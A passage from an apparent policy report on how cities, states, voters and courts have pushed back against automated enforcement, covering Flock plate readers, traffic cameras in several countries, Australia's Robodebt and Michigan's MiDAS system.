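Flock sells access to a network, so each customer that leaves makes the product slightly worse for the rest. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, said the cancellations could reduce the network's reach. Richmond's mayor said the cameras had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them.

News about the cameras also spreads between neighbouring communities. After revelations in nearby Eugene, Springfield, Oregon, cancelled its contract before its cameras were in use. Around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, several police departments and a county sheriff ended their contracts in a joint statement after learning that their data had gone out of state. Ending contracts together is easier for a police chief who might hesitate to be the only one in the county without plate readers.

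Flock also lost a planned partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. Ring had announced in October 2025 that police who use Flock would be able to ask Ring's customers for footage. The companies cancelled the plan in February 2026, before it had started and days after Ring's Super Bowl advertisement drew complaints about surveillance. They said the work would have taken more time and resources than they expected.

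Cameras can remain on a city's streets after it leaves the network. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but cameras belonging to other municipalities remain inside the city limits. Private customers can also keep theirs.

### Texas cuts the money

The annual fee makes the cameras vulnerable only if the city pays it. In Texas the state often paid instead. In 2023 the legislature unanimously added $1 a year to the cost of car insurance to fight catalytic converter theft. The Texas Tribune (2026) traced the money through the records of 101 city councils and county commissions. The Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, a small agency whose board is mostly appointed by the governor, had spent at least $30 million of it on at least 3,200 Flock cameras, which would be about one in four of the Flock cameras in the state.

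Grants ranged from $7,000 for two cameras in Bellmead to almost $1.7 million for 201 in Dallas. They covered the entire cost of El Paso's 150 cameras and Laredo's 165. Cibolo, a city of 36,000 people, went from 11 cameras to 52. The bill's author and its House sponsor both said that nobody had discussed surveillance cameras when the legislature considered the bill. A council that gets its cameras free has no annual fee to debate, so it loses its most routine occasion to ask whether it still wants them.

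In late August 2026, while the Tribune was asking about its findings, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from funding Flock cameras. Dallas police soon said they would shut down 321 cameras that state grants had paid for. El Paso gave up all 150 of its cameras, and its council barred officials from deploying such cameras again without its approval. Plano disabled its cameras, and Stephens County dropped its plan to install some. Killeen was still waiting for guidance on its 76 cameras. Abbott left the final choice to cities and said most of the money came from the federal government.

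The order had much less effect on the state's own network. The Texas Tribune found that the Department of Public Safety, the state police, would pause new installations but keep using its existing cameras, which numbered at least 940. Outside agencies and the department's own officers searched that network about 615,000 times in June, or once every four seconds. Nearly half the searches came from other states. A total of 3,075 agencies had searched the network, although the department had said that only agencies with signed agreements could see the data, and it had 206 such agreements in Texas. The department restricted access after the Tribune asked about the discrepancy.

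A state network can also undo a city's decision. In April 2026, after Austin and several other Texas cities and counties had left Flock, the chair of the grant-making authority suggested putting state police cameras on state land inside places that didn't want them. "And there's nothing that they can tell us," he said. He told the Tribune that police need the cameras in those areas too.

### Florida takes away the roadside

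Days after Abbott's order, Governor Ron DeSantis banned Flock cameras from Florida's state highways. The ban didn't cancel any contracts, but the state's transport department revoked the permits for cameras beside state roads, which left the contracts with little value. Leon, Wakulla, Franklin and Liberty counties terminated theirs, as did Panama City and Live Oak. The sheriff's office in Okaloosa County said it would remove all its plate readers.

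The Institute for Justice's database lists at least eleven exits as results of the Texas or Florida orders. That is about one in twenty of the exits since the start of August, so the governors mostly followed a movement that cities and counties had begun. Abbott himself pointed out that Texas cities were already unplugging their cameras. Both governors had also just seen police officers charged with misusing the system, and Abbott's opponent in the November election was running advertisements that blamed him for the surveillance.

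State legislatures have been slower to act. California's legislature ended its session without passing a bill to regulate plate readers, which pleased the state sheriffs' association. A governor can quickly cut off a grant or cancel a permit, but legislators can pass a statute only if a majority agrees on what police may still do.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, residents of at least two places voted directly on plate readers. League City, a Houston suburb of about 120,000 people, asked whether its police should continue to use them at fixed locations on public roads. Percival (2026), in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, reports an unofficial result of 25,436 against and 21,673 in favour, with some returns still missing from one of the city's two counties. The vote was advisory, but in October the council had unanimously agreed to abide by it and, if the answer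 was no, to remove or cover the city's 55 cameras within 72 hours of certification.

York, a coastal town in Maine, had only four cameras, as The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine* reported before the vote. Residents gathered signatures for a measure to remove them, and the town paused the cameras until the vote. Voters approved the measure, which also requires the town to ask them before it installs any new surveillance technology. In League City, a later council could sign a new contract without asking voters.

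In *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, Lipton (2026) writes for EFF that voters "overwhelmingly" decided against the devices. That word doesn't fit League City, where 46 percent of voters wanted to keep the cameras. Voters there were much more closely divided than the unanimous votes in many councils would suggest. People who attend weekday evening council meetings tend to be the ones who object, and most council members had no better measure of opinion than who came. League City is a single suburb, but its vote is a reason to doubt that the public as a whole has turned against plate readers.

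### Why left and right joined

Progressive immigration groups and Republican legislators, who are rarely on the same side in disputes over policing, both found something to fear in the license plate reader network. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, points to reports that a Texas sheriff's office used it to search for a woman who had had an abortion and that federal agents used it to identify people at a gun show. People who are unconcerned about one of these searches may well be alarmed by the other.

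Republicans have mostly objected on constitutional grounds. Two Texas state representatives, Brian Harrison and Mitch Little, plan bills to ban the cameras because they believe the devices violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Harrison had voted for the $1 insurance fee but said he wouldn't have if he had known where the money would go. Little questions why police in Pampa, at the other end of the state, should be able to look up people in Lewisville. In Maine, three Republican legislators started a petition for a local ban in Auburn (Davis, 2026, *State legislators start petition to ban Flock cameras*). Auburn's council had cut the cameras from its budget a month earlier, so a ban would mainly have kept them from coming back.

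The two sides agree on little beyond ending the contract. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who ran against Abbott, wanted the state's cameras taken down but could accept them for border security. The Democratic senator who wrote the insurance bill was surprised to learn about the cameras but still had no plans to change the grant rules. Republicans are divided too, since President Trump has said he likes the technology. Ending the contract suits this kind of coalition because its members only have to agree that the city should stop paying. They can leave open whether police should need a warrant, how long anyone should keep the data, and whether a different supplier would be acceptable.

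### The case for keeping the cameras

Many officials who gave up the cameras agreed that they work. "They definitely work, and they definitely have privacy concerns," said League City's mayor, Nick Long, who cited the recovery of a missing 15-year-old. In Wylie, Texas, the assistant police chief listed crimes that officers had solved with the cameras' help, including a murder in 2026. He told the council that his department could "do more with less", according to FOX 4's *Wylie becomes latest North Texas city to end Flock camera use* (2026). The city did not dispute the list, but objected that its contract did not require enough protection against misuse by other agencies.

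The police case for license plate readers is strongest for crimes with no witnesses. A thief can cut out a catalytic converter and drive off, and the car is often the only lead. A police sergeant in Pasadena, Texas, told the grant-making authority that the cameras produced more leads than six extra investigators could follow up. Officers elsewhere say the network matters most when a suspect crosses into another jurisdiction, which is also when police share data in the way residents object to. A corporal in Coweta County, Georgia, whose office ran 6,700 searches of the Texas state network in June, said investigators search nationally when they don't know where a vehicle has gone.

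The authority's grants were meant to address catalytic converter theft. It reports that in 2025 police searched plate reader data 62,000 times in connection with that crime and cleared about 1,660 cases, or one for every 37 searches. That is a real benefit if the cameras were responsible for most of the clearances. But the figures don't show how many cases police would have cleared otherwise, and they come from the agency that paid for the cameras. Some small departments were disappointed with the cameras. Salida, Colorado, cancelled its contract for lack of results, and the sheriff in Bland County, Virginia, mentioned how few stolen vehicles they had helped to recover.

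Neither tracker records decisions to keep the cameras, such as Kyle's, so they don't show how many councils debated the question in 2026 and voted to continue.

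## Traffic cameras: ballots, unpaid fines, vandalism and bans

A city that gives up license plate readers saves the annual fee, but one that switches off its traffic cameras usually has to replace the fines they brought in, so officials are slower to end traffic camera programmes. Opponents of traffic cameras can also argue that whoever runs them earns money from the fines, an argument they can't use against plate readers.

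### How a camera produces a fine

Arizona ran speed cameras on its state highways from October 2008 to July 2010. The Arizona Auditor General's *Department of Public Safety—Photo Enforcement Program* (2010) describes how they worked. A camera photographed the driver and rear plate of any vehicle going at least 11 mph over the limit. The supplier, Redflex, discarded unclear pictures, eliminating 47 percent of nearly 1.7 million detections in the first year. Because Arizona holds the driver liable, staff then had to identify the driver, partly from licence photographs. If they succeeded, Redflex mailed a notice for $181.50. The recipient could pay, deny being the driver or ask for a hearing.

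Redflex earned about $30 for each ticket that a driver paid, according to WVIA's *Intense Backlash Against Arizona Speed Cameras* (2010). Its spokesman, Jay Heiler, denied that this gave the company a reason to ticket innocent people. He said an officer reviewed every violation, and a company that sent out false tickets would quickly go out of business. He thought people objected to the cameras because they were being caught more often. His answer doesn't address how many cameras a state installs or how strictly it sets them. Arizona had a financial interest in those decisions, because the governor's budget had projected $90 million from the cameras in their first year.

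Los Angeles instead paid its supplier a flat fee of $8,125 a month for each intersection, reduced only if too many photographs were unusable, according to *Photo Red Light Program*, a report by the city's chief legislative analyst (Miller, 2011). The company therefore gained nothing from an extra ticket, but of each $480 fine, about $157 went to the city, $246 to the state and $77 to the county.

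Speed cameras also bring in less money if they succeed in reducing speeding. One camera on a Phoenix freeway detected 21,027 speeding vehicles in November 2008, its first full month, and 2,495 the following September. The department running the programme welcomed the drop as a sign that drivers were slowing down, but any government that has already budgeted for the fines depends on drivers continuing to speed.

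### Sixteen years of lost ballots

American voters have nearly always rejected traffic cameras in public votes. The fullest count is the *List of Public Votes Against Red Light Cameras and Speed Cameras* (2025), from TheNewspaper, a website that opposes them. It covers about 1.26 million voters in twelve states, the vast majority of whom voted against cameras. The site's earlier article, *Red Light Cameras Routed at Ballot Box*, counted fifteen public votes up to November 2010, and voters rejected cameras in all of them. The share against ranged from 53 percent in Houston to 86 percent in Sulphur, Louisiana. The site has an interest in the result, but other sources agree with it where they overlap. Safety+Health's *Cities vote on red-light camera enforcement* gives almost identical figures for Houston, Anaheim and Mukilteo, taken from county election results. In 2014, voters rejected cameras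 by roughly three to one in another four prominent votes (Autoblog, 2014).

Most places that vote on traffic cameras already have an organised opposition, because residents who are content with their cameras have no reason to collect signatures. The cities that vote are therefore not a random sample. Officials initiated a few of the votes. Anaheim's mayor and council proposed a ban, and 73 percent of voters approved it. In South Euclid, Ohio, officials asked voters in 2025 to lift a 2011 ban, and voters refused.

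In a January 2009 survey of 500 registered Arizona voters, 63 percent wanted to keep the state's traffic cameras, as did 55 percent of those who had received a camera ticket. Yet 55 percent of the whole sample thought most Arizonans were opposed. In November 2026, 61 percent of the state's voters approved Proposition 319, a measure against traffic cameras, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026). Opinion may have changed in seventeen years, and the questions were different. Still, a survey also reaches people who mildly approve of cameras and would never campaign for them.

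The effect of a winning ballot measure depends on its wording. After voters in Arlington, Texas, amended the city charter in 2015, the city immediately ended its camera contract and police dismissed all outstanding violations, according to the City of Arlington. Ballotpedia's *City of Tucson Photographic Traffic Enforcement Ban Initiative, Proposition 201 (November 2015)* explains that Tucson's measure barred the city from prosecuting anyone on camera evidence alone, so it needed a human witness at the scene. In Washington State, cities and suppliers sued to keep measures off the ballot, and most became advisory votes that left the decision to the city council, according to the Washington Policy Center.

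Traffic cameras kept spreading elsewhere after voters rejected them. Autoblog noted in 2014 that the number of red-light camera programmes had fallen over two years, while the number of speed camera programmes had kept growing.

### Houston, 2010

Houston's council authorised red-light cameras in December 2004 and hired American Traffic Solutions two years later to run 70 of them. By the November 2010 vote on banning them, the cameras had produced more than 800,000 tickets and $44 million in fines, according to CultureMap Houston's *Houston's red light cameras stuck on yellow*. Opponents led by brothers Paul and Randy Kubosh had handed in 20,000 signatures for a charter amendment to ban the cameras (Ballotpedia's *Houston Red Light Camera Ban Question (November 2010)*).

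*Houston voters put the brakes on the city's 70 red-light cameras*, published by The Box Houston, reported that nearly all of Houston's council members and the police department favoured the cameras. American Traffic Solutions spent $1.7 million, or about $5 for every vote cast, and outspent its opponents ten to one, but lost with 47 percent of the vote. The city controller then warned that Houston would have $10 million less in the next year's budget, which was already heading for an $80 million shortfall.

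The city changed its charter and cancelled the contract, which ran until 2014. On the same day, it asked a federal court to decide what it owed the company. In June 2011, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *City of Houston v. American Traffic Solutions, Inc.*, ruled the voters' measure invalid. Houston's charter lets citizens repeal an ordinance by referendum, but only within 30 days of its adoption. Judge Lynn Hughes found that the measure only repealed the 2004 ordinance, so it was a referendum regardless of what its sponsors called it. The deadline had passed in January 2005, before anyone in Houston had received a camera ticket.

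Hughes pointed out that opponents could still elect a different council, and had already had three chances since the deadline. He also held that a government that breaks a contract has to accept the consequences. The vote therefore neither required the city to stop the cameras nor excused it from paying for them.

The council gave up the cameras anyway. They were turned off for good in August 2011, and Houston agreed to pay the company $4.8 million, according to ITS International. The money was to come from fines the city was holding and from about $25 million in unpaid tickets. Automotive Fleet reported that the council approved the contract settlement by 13 votes to 4.

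### Refusing to pay in Arizona and Los Angeles

Drivers can weaken a camera programme without a vote if enough of them ignore their tickets. Ignoring tickets was easy in Arizona and Los Angeles because the authorities did little to people who didn't respond.

| | Arizona highways | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Type of camera | Speed | Red light |
| Fine | $181.50 | $480 |
| Tickets issued | Almost 653,000 payable notices in the first year | About 45,000 a year |
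| Share paid | 38% | About 60%, or 23% by the police department's count |
| Supplier's pay | About $30 per paid ticket | Up to $8,125 a month per intersection |
| End | July 2010, contract not renewed | July 2011, council vote |

An Arizona driver who ignored the first notice of a camera ticket received a formal citation after about 60 days. If she ignored that too, a process server had to deliver it to her address within 90 days, or the case ended. Servers reached only 18 percent of the nearly 184,000 drivers at this stage. Those drivers owed $221.50, which was the original $181.50 plus $40. Ignoring a ticket therefore cost about $40 on average, compared with $181.50 for paying it. Drivers who realized this and stopped paying added to the workload of servers who were already running out of time to deliver citations.

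Denying the offence worked even better. Nearly 349,000 people said that someone else had been driving, which they could do without naming the driver, and the department rejected just 765 of those claims. One Phoenix man avoided 37 tickets by wearing a monkey mask. Some officials also refused to cooperate. John Keegan, a judge who thought the cameras were unconstitutional, dismissed more than 7,000 violations, according to the Portland Press Herald.

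The programme raised $37 million in its first year instead of $90 million. Unpaid fines were one reason, but the state had also installed fewer cameras than planned and drivers had slowed down. The supplier bore much of the loss, receiving only $4.6 million of the $20.4 million the legislature had set aside for it in the first fiscal year. Local courts also struggled with the cost, which Maricopa County put at $21.60 per case. The state planned to give them $2 per citation.

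Non-payment made the programme a disappointment, but the state still made money from it. By October 2009, about $19 million from the cameras had gone into the state's general fund. Governor Jan Brewer, who had inherited the cameras from her predecessor, said she would let the contract expire because they existed only to raise money, which she called "inherently wrong and un-American". By then, volunteers were collecting signatures for a ballot measure and legislators had introduced several bills to end the programme. The programme had mailed about 1.1 million tickets worth $200.7 million by the time it shut down, according to The Truth About Cars' *Arizona* (2010). If drivers had paid most of that, the state, which was short of money, would have found it much harder to give up the cameras.

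Los Angeles owed its camera supplier up to $3.1 million a year whether or not drivers paid their fines. The city kept about $129 of each paid fine after a court deduction, so drivers had to pay more than half of its 45,000 annual tickets to cover the supplier's fee, and police salaries were an additional cost.

Sources disagree on how many drivers paid. The Los Angeles Police Department's *City Council Motion Relative to Controller's Audit* (2010) gave a collection rate of 23 percent for the 2009–10 fiscal year, while Miller used about 60 percent. Miller's figure fits the city's revenue better, since its share of about $4.4 million in 2010 implies some 28,000 paid tickets. The police may have counted only payments that arrived within the year, and many came later. The city controller found that the cameras had lost $2.5 million over two years, but Miller expected them to roughly break even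 if the city kept them.

The Los Angeles Superior Court was responsible for the weak enforcement. Tickets went to a vehicle's registered owner, who might not have been driving. If the owner didn't respond, the court sent the debt to a collection agency but refused to notify the state's motor vehicle department, because an innocent person could then lose their licence. Courts in San Diego, Riverside and two other counties did notify the department, and the police said this worked very well.

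In June 2011, a member of the Los Angeles Police Commission described the city's red-light camera scheme as "truly a voluntary citation program" (The Truth About Cars' *California* (2011)). The news that paying was effectively voluntary infuriated drivers who had paid, and some demanded refunds without success. In July, the council voted 13–0 to end the programme (Los Angeles Times' *L.A. City Council shuts down red-light cameras* (2011)). Bernard Parks voted to end it but said he still supported the cameras and hoped to bring them back. The Los Angeles City Council (2011) told staff to negotiate a gradual exit, partly because the supplier held the evidence for some 65,000 unpaid tickets.

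Non-payment alone can't explain Los Angeles's decision to stop issuing camera tickets. Twenty-two other jurisdictions in the same county kept issuing them, and Beverly Hills collected more than $800,000 in five months. Los Angeles was barely breaking even, so it had little to lose by stopping. It also had to justify fines of almost $500 to residents who had paid them while their neighbours ignored theirs.

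### Attacks on cameras in France and London

French drivers attacked speed cameras on a far larger scale than drivers in any other country in this comparison, but the government rebuilt the network. In July 2018, the government cut the speed limit on many two-lane roads from 90 to 80 km/h. Damage to cameras rose that summer and surged after the yellow vest protests began in November. By January 2019, protesters had damaged 60 percent of the country's fixed cameras, an interior ministry spokesman told CNN (2019). In March, the interior minister put the figure at 75 percent, according to The Connexion.

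In 2021, replying in *Sécurité routière* to a parliamentary question from Naegelen, the ministry rejected the earlier 75 percent figure. It said that vandals had destroyed 25 percent of the cameras and that 83 percent of the damage was graffiti, which crews cleaned off within three days. Much of the gap arises because the 75 percent figure includes any damage, while the 25 percent figure includes only destruction. The ministry also had different reasons to choose each number, since in 2019 it was condemning the protesters and in 2021 it was defending the €190 million it had spent on automated enforcement.

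Even the lower figure meant a serious loss, as the state had expected €928 million from speed cameras in 2018 and fell €209 million short. It responded by spending more, and by the end of 2020 it had replaced every destroyed camera outside the motorways with a taller model that was harder to reach, according to the ministry's answer to Gouttefarde (2018), in *Dégradations des radars automatiques*. By 2022, damage had fallen almost to its 2016 level, as the government told Lelouis (2023), in *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars*.

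The government made a concession to the protesters by letting local authorities return to the 90 km/h limit, as The Connexion's *Tough new radars brought in as 80kph limit is eased* reported. It kept the speed cameras. The attacks on cameras may not have led even to this concession, because about 70 percent of the population opposed the lower limit and the yellow vests had also blocked roads across the country.

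London's authorities did not give way to camera vandalism. The city charges drivers of older, more polluting vehicles to enter its Ultra Low Emission Zone and enforces the charge with cameras that read number plates. In August 2023 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, extended the zone to every borough. Police recorded 987 crimes against the cameras in seven months of that year, including 220 thefts (Guernsey Press, *Ulez cameras vandalised and stolen with 987 crimes recorded in seven months*, 2023). Transport for London, which runs the scheme, was installing 2,750 cameras for the expansion (City A.M., *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion*). It replaced damaged cameras as soon as it could and said it had enough others to keep the zone working (City A.M., *ULEZ camera vandalism requiring ‘significant amount’ of resources from Met*).

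Campaigners counted 4,536 damaged cameras in little over a year, far more than the police did, and estimated that repairs could have cost £45 million. Transport for London told South West Londoner (*More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023*) that the true cost was "significantly lower", but it wouldn't give a figure because it didn't want to publicise the attacks. The attacks failed to remove the cameras and left Londoners knowing less about their cost. Transport for London also resisted a formal request for its camera costs, which ended up before the ICO, Britain's information regulator.

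### Ontario's ban

Ontario's speed cameras suffered much less damage, but the province still banned them. More than 40 municipalities had installed over 700 of them since 2019. In 2025, vandals cut down 17 in Toronto over two days, and Premier Doug Ford began pushing in earnest for a ban. According to CHCH's *Ontario speed cameras to soon be removed after bill passes*, his government put the ban in a bill to cut red tape, limited debate on it and skipped public hearings. The bill passed on 30 October, and the ban took effect on 14 November.

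Who had the power to remove the cameras, and what they stood to lose, mattered more than the amount of damage. France kept its cameras even after losing 1,663 of them in four years. Its national government wanted the cameras and collected the fines. In Ontario, municipalities ran the cameras and relied on the fines, while the province could ban them without giving up that income itself. John Fraser, an opposition leader, accused Ford of siding with the vandals. The timing suggests that the vandalism may have influenced the ban, but it doesn't show that Ford would have left the cameras alone if there had been no vandalism.

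Ontario Premier Doug Ford called speed cameras a "cash grab". The Government of Ontario's *Replacing speed cameras with traffic-calming measures* argues that a ticket that arrives weeks later does not stop a driver from speeding now, and makes life more expensive. It cites $7 million raised by one Toronto camera and 30,000 tickets issued in three weeks in the city of Vaughan. Toronto's mayor, Olivia Chow, replied that fines had helped pay for more than 900 crossing guards and 18 police officers. The transport minister cited this as proof that the city depended on the money, CP24 reported.

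More than 20 Ontario mayors asked the province to adjust the speed camera programme instead of scrapping it, and the Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police advised against the ban. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had found that cameras reduced the number of speeding vehicles in urban school zones by 45 percent. Burlington's mayor, Marianne Meed Ward, responded to the revenue argument by saying that fines make lawbreakers, rather than taxpayers, pay for road safety. The province has since promised $210 million of public money for speed bumps, roundabouts, signs and policing, but when it passed the ban it had no date for when these would be ready. Months later, *Speeding spiked in Toronto after province pulled speed cameras* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported higher speeds at 101 of 104 sites.

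Toronto had come to rely on fines to pay for staff such as crossing guards, whom it would need even if every driver obeyed the limit. That is a bad way to fund them, but it is an argument for spending the fines differently. A province worried about a cash grab could have taken the revenue from the cities, or capped it, and left the cameras in school zones.

### Whether a provincial ban is a public rejection

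The evidence that Ontario's public wanted the ban is thin. In an Abacus Data poll published the day before the ban took effect, 50 percent preferred other measures, such as speed bumps, roundabouts and more policing, while 33 percent preferred cameras and 17 percent were unsure. But someone who would rather have a speed bump may still want to keep the camera until the speed bump is built. The poll question, as reported, also didn't cover who should decide.

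Some councils wanted to keep their cameras. The City of Mississauga's *Just because there are no speed cameras* (2025) credits its 22 cameras with cutting speeds by an average of 9 km/h. The mayor and council lobbied Ford for weeks to allow cameras at least in school zones, according to INsauga's *Last day for speed cameras in Mississauga and across Ontario* (2025). He refused, and the province overruled the elected council without anyone asking residents about the cameras.

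The province does have a case, though. Drivers cross city limits every day, and a commuter fined by a neighbouring city can vote for the provincial government but not for that city's council. Ford was also accountable to far more people than any one mayor. On balance, Ontario's ban was an elected government's rollback, with support from some of the public. It is weaker evidence of what residents wanted than Houston's vote, even though it was much more effective.

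Arizona's Proposition 319 also overrides cities, but with more public involvement. It bans new cameras statewide, even in cities that might want them, but lets a city keep existing ones if its voters agree (The Phoenix Focal, *Arizona Voters Approve Prop 319, Forcing Local Ballot Fights Over Traffic Cameras*, 2026). Mesa will probably vote in November 2027 on whether to keep its 17 intersection cameras and nine school-zone cameras. Republican legislators put the measure on the ballot, and it passed as voters gave Democrats control of both chambers (Gluck, *Arizona voters approved most GOP-backed ballot measures*, 2026). It probably drew support from both parties. The campaign had set privacy against safety at intersections (Wong, *2026 Election*, 2026).

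## Courts and inquiries against automated debt and fraud systems

Most challenges to automated debt and fraud systems have gone through courts, tribunals and official inquiries, because benefit claimants had no supplier's contract to cancel and little hope of winning a public vote. They also couldn't safely ignore the demands, as Arizona drivers could with camera tickets, usually without paying anything. Australians who ignored a Robodebt letter ended up owing money, which the government could take from their tax refunds or bank accounts.

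### How averaging created a debt

Robodebt's averaging could assign people income in fortnights when they had earned nothing. The size of the resulting debt depended on how quickly the rules cut benefits as income rose.

A simplified example shows how this produced a bill. A woman earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight.

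| In each fortnight on benefits | True figures | Averaged figures |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$500 (A$13,000 ÷ 26) |
| Earnings above A$150 | A$0 | A$350 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$175 |
| False debt over 13 fortnights | None | A$2,275 |

The real income test was more complicated, but the error arose in the same way. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight but goes wrong for casual workers and people who move in and out of jobs. The tax policy blog Austaxpolicy points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

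*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first class action settlement, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Having to disprove a debt

A creditor normally has to prove a debt, but Robodebt left welfare recipients to disprove theirs by the deadline in an automated letter. Murphy found that people often struggled to produce payslips and bank statements from several years earlier.

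Some people never saw the letters about their debts. Deanna Amato, a local government worker in Melbourne, learned of hers in January 2019, when the welfare agency Centrelink took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink had been writing to her old address, according to the law professor Carney (2019).

Some people who received robodebts had been overpaid. When Centrelink recalculated some debts from real payslips, the new figure was at least as high as the amount it had already collected. Even so, the government had no legal basis for any debt that rested on income averaging alone.

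### Tribunal rulings the government could ignore

The government had early warning that averaging might be unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed out that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that officials would not change how they assessed income. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's account of how this happened. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

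Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was cheaper and less formal than a court. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government didn't challenge these decisions in court and kept averaging. Each decision cancelled or changed one person's debt, whereas a loss in the Federal Court could have undermined all the debts based on averaging.

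Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023), in *Automated States*, report that tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of robodebts, and only for people with the means to appeal. They conclude that the government "gamed" the appeals process. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing the tribunal's first-level decisions on important points of law and making sure senior officials hear about them. Claimants who don't know that 28 people have already won on the same point are much more likely to give up and pay.

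### The Amato case

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, went to the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, and then Amato. Centrelink said Amato owed A$2,754 for student payments she had received in 2012. After she sued, it recalculated the debt at A$1.48 and refunded the money it had taken, as The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reported.

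"I'm stunned that it was recalculated so easily after I took legal action," Amato said. The recalculation created a legal problem, because if an agency clears the debt of anyone who sues, a judge may have nothing left to decide and the agency can keep billing everyone else.

Amato's lawyers continued the case. On 25 November 2019, the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully in averaging her income, adding a 10 percent penalty and seizing her refund. It agreed to pay her A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid. Two days later, the court made orders that both sides had agreed to.

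No judge ruled on income averaging after a contested hearing. By the time the court made its orders, Centrelink had told staff in an internal email to stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The Solicitor-General had advised in September, while the government was defending the test cases, that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The threat of a binding judgment probably ended the scheme.

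### Refunds and a first settlement

The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on 19 November 2019, a few days before the government's concession. The class eventually included about 648,000 people. The government admitted that averaging gave it no legal basis for a debt but denied that it had to return the money, arguing that some claimants had been overpaid. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund everyone who had paid a debt based on averaging.

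The two sides settled on the first day of the trial, in November 2020. The government agreed to pay A$112 million. It had already refunded nearly A$708 million, so the settlement mostly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. The claimants' legal costs took A$8.4 million of the settlement, and about 394,000 people shared the rest, an average of roughly A$260 each. Another 202,000 got nothing, mainly because the government had worked out their debts from their own payslips or bank statements.

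Murphy accepted that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

### What the Royal Commission changed

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. Its July 2023 report called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commission also made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen when they settled.

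These documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To win, claimants have to show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew or didn't care that it would probably harm them. In September 2024, two members of the class asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement on this basis. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026.

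The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million. The additional money includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administering it and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A company that funded the litigation receives A$35 million of the compensation.

People who paid a debt based on averaging can generally take A$1,750 without proving harm. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can take A$1,000 if they show the demand caused them a loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Someone who became mentally ill because of a close relative's death can also claim if a robodebt contributed to that death.

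Around 125,000 people have registered for the settlement, fewer than a third of the number who received unlawful debts, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The first settlement didn't require people to register, and one objector warned the court that many of the poorest claimants wouldn't realise they had to.

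AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says that victims will receive their money before the end of 2026. But the court projects that the last fixed payments will be made in February 2027 and the last individual ones in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. In September 2026, Parliament passed a law exempting the payments from specified rules, as recorded in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Under the plan AAP described, the payments won't count as taxable income or reduce anyone's benefits.

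SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so it includes about A$1 billion that the government never collected and A$751 million that was claimants' own money. The settlements cost about A$660 million, not counting the expense of running the scheme and undoing it.

### Officials and ministers

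The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them, both senior officials, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department while it was helping to prepare the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

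The NACC didn't refer either official to prosecutors. It had made both answer questions, which helped investigators establish what happened, but a criminal court couldn't use their key admissions, and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough.

The NACC found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. The Royal Commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal warning had disappeared from the proposal. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the NACC's findings clear him of that too. Sixteen people faced referral to the public service's disciplinary body, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*.

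### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Under Robodebt, people were accused of owing money. From October 2013 until August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide that people had committed fraud.

MiDAS compared what claimants reported with their employers' records. When the two conflicted, it sent claimants a short questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking once they found work. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud by default. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could create a conflict by spreading an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly across the weeks.

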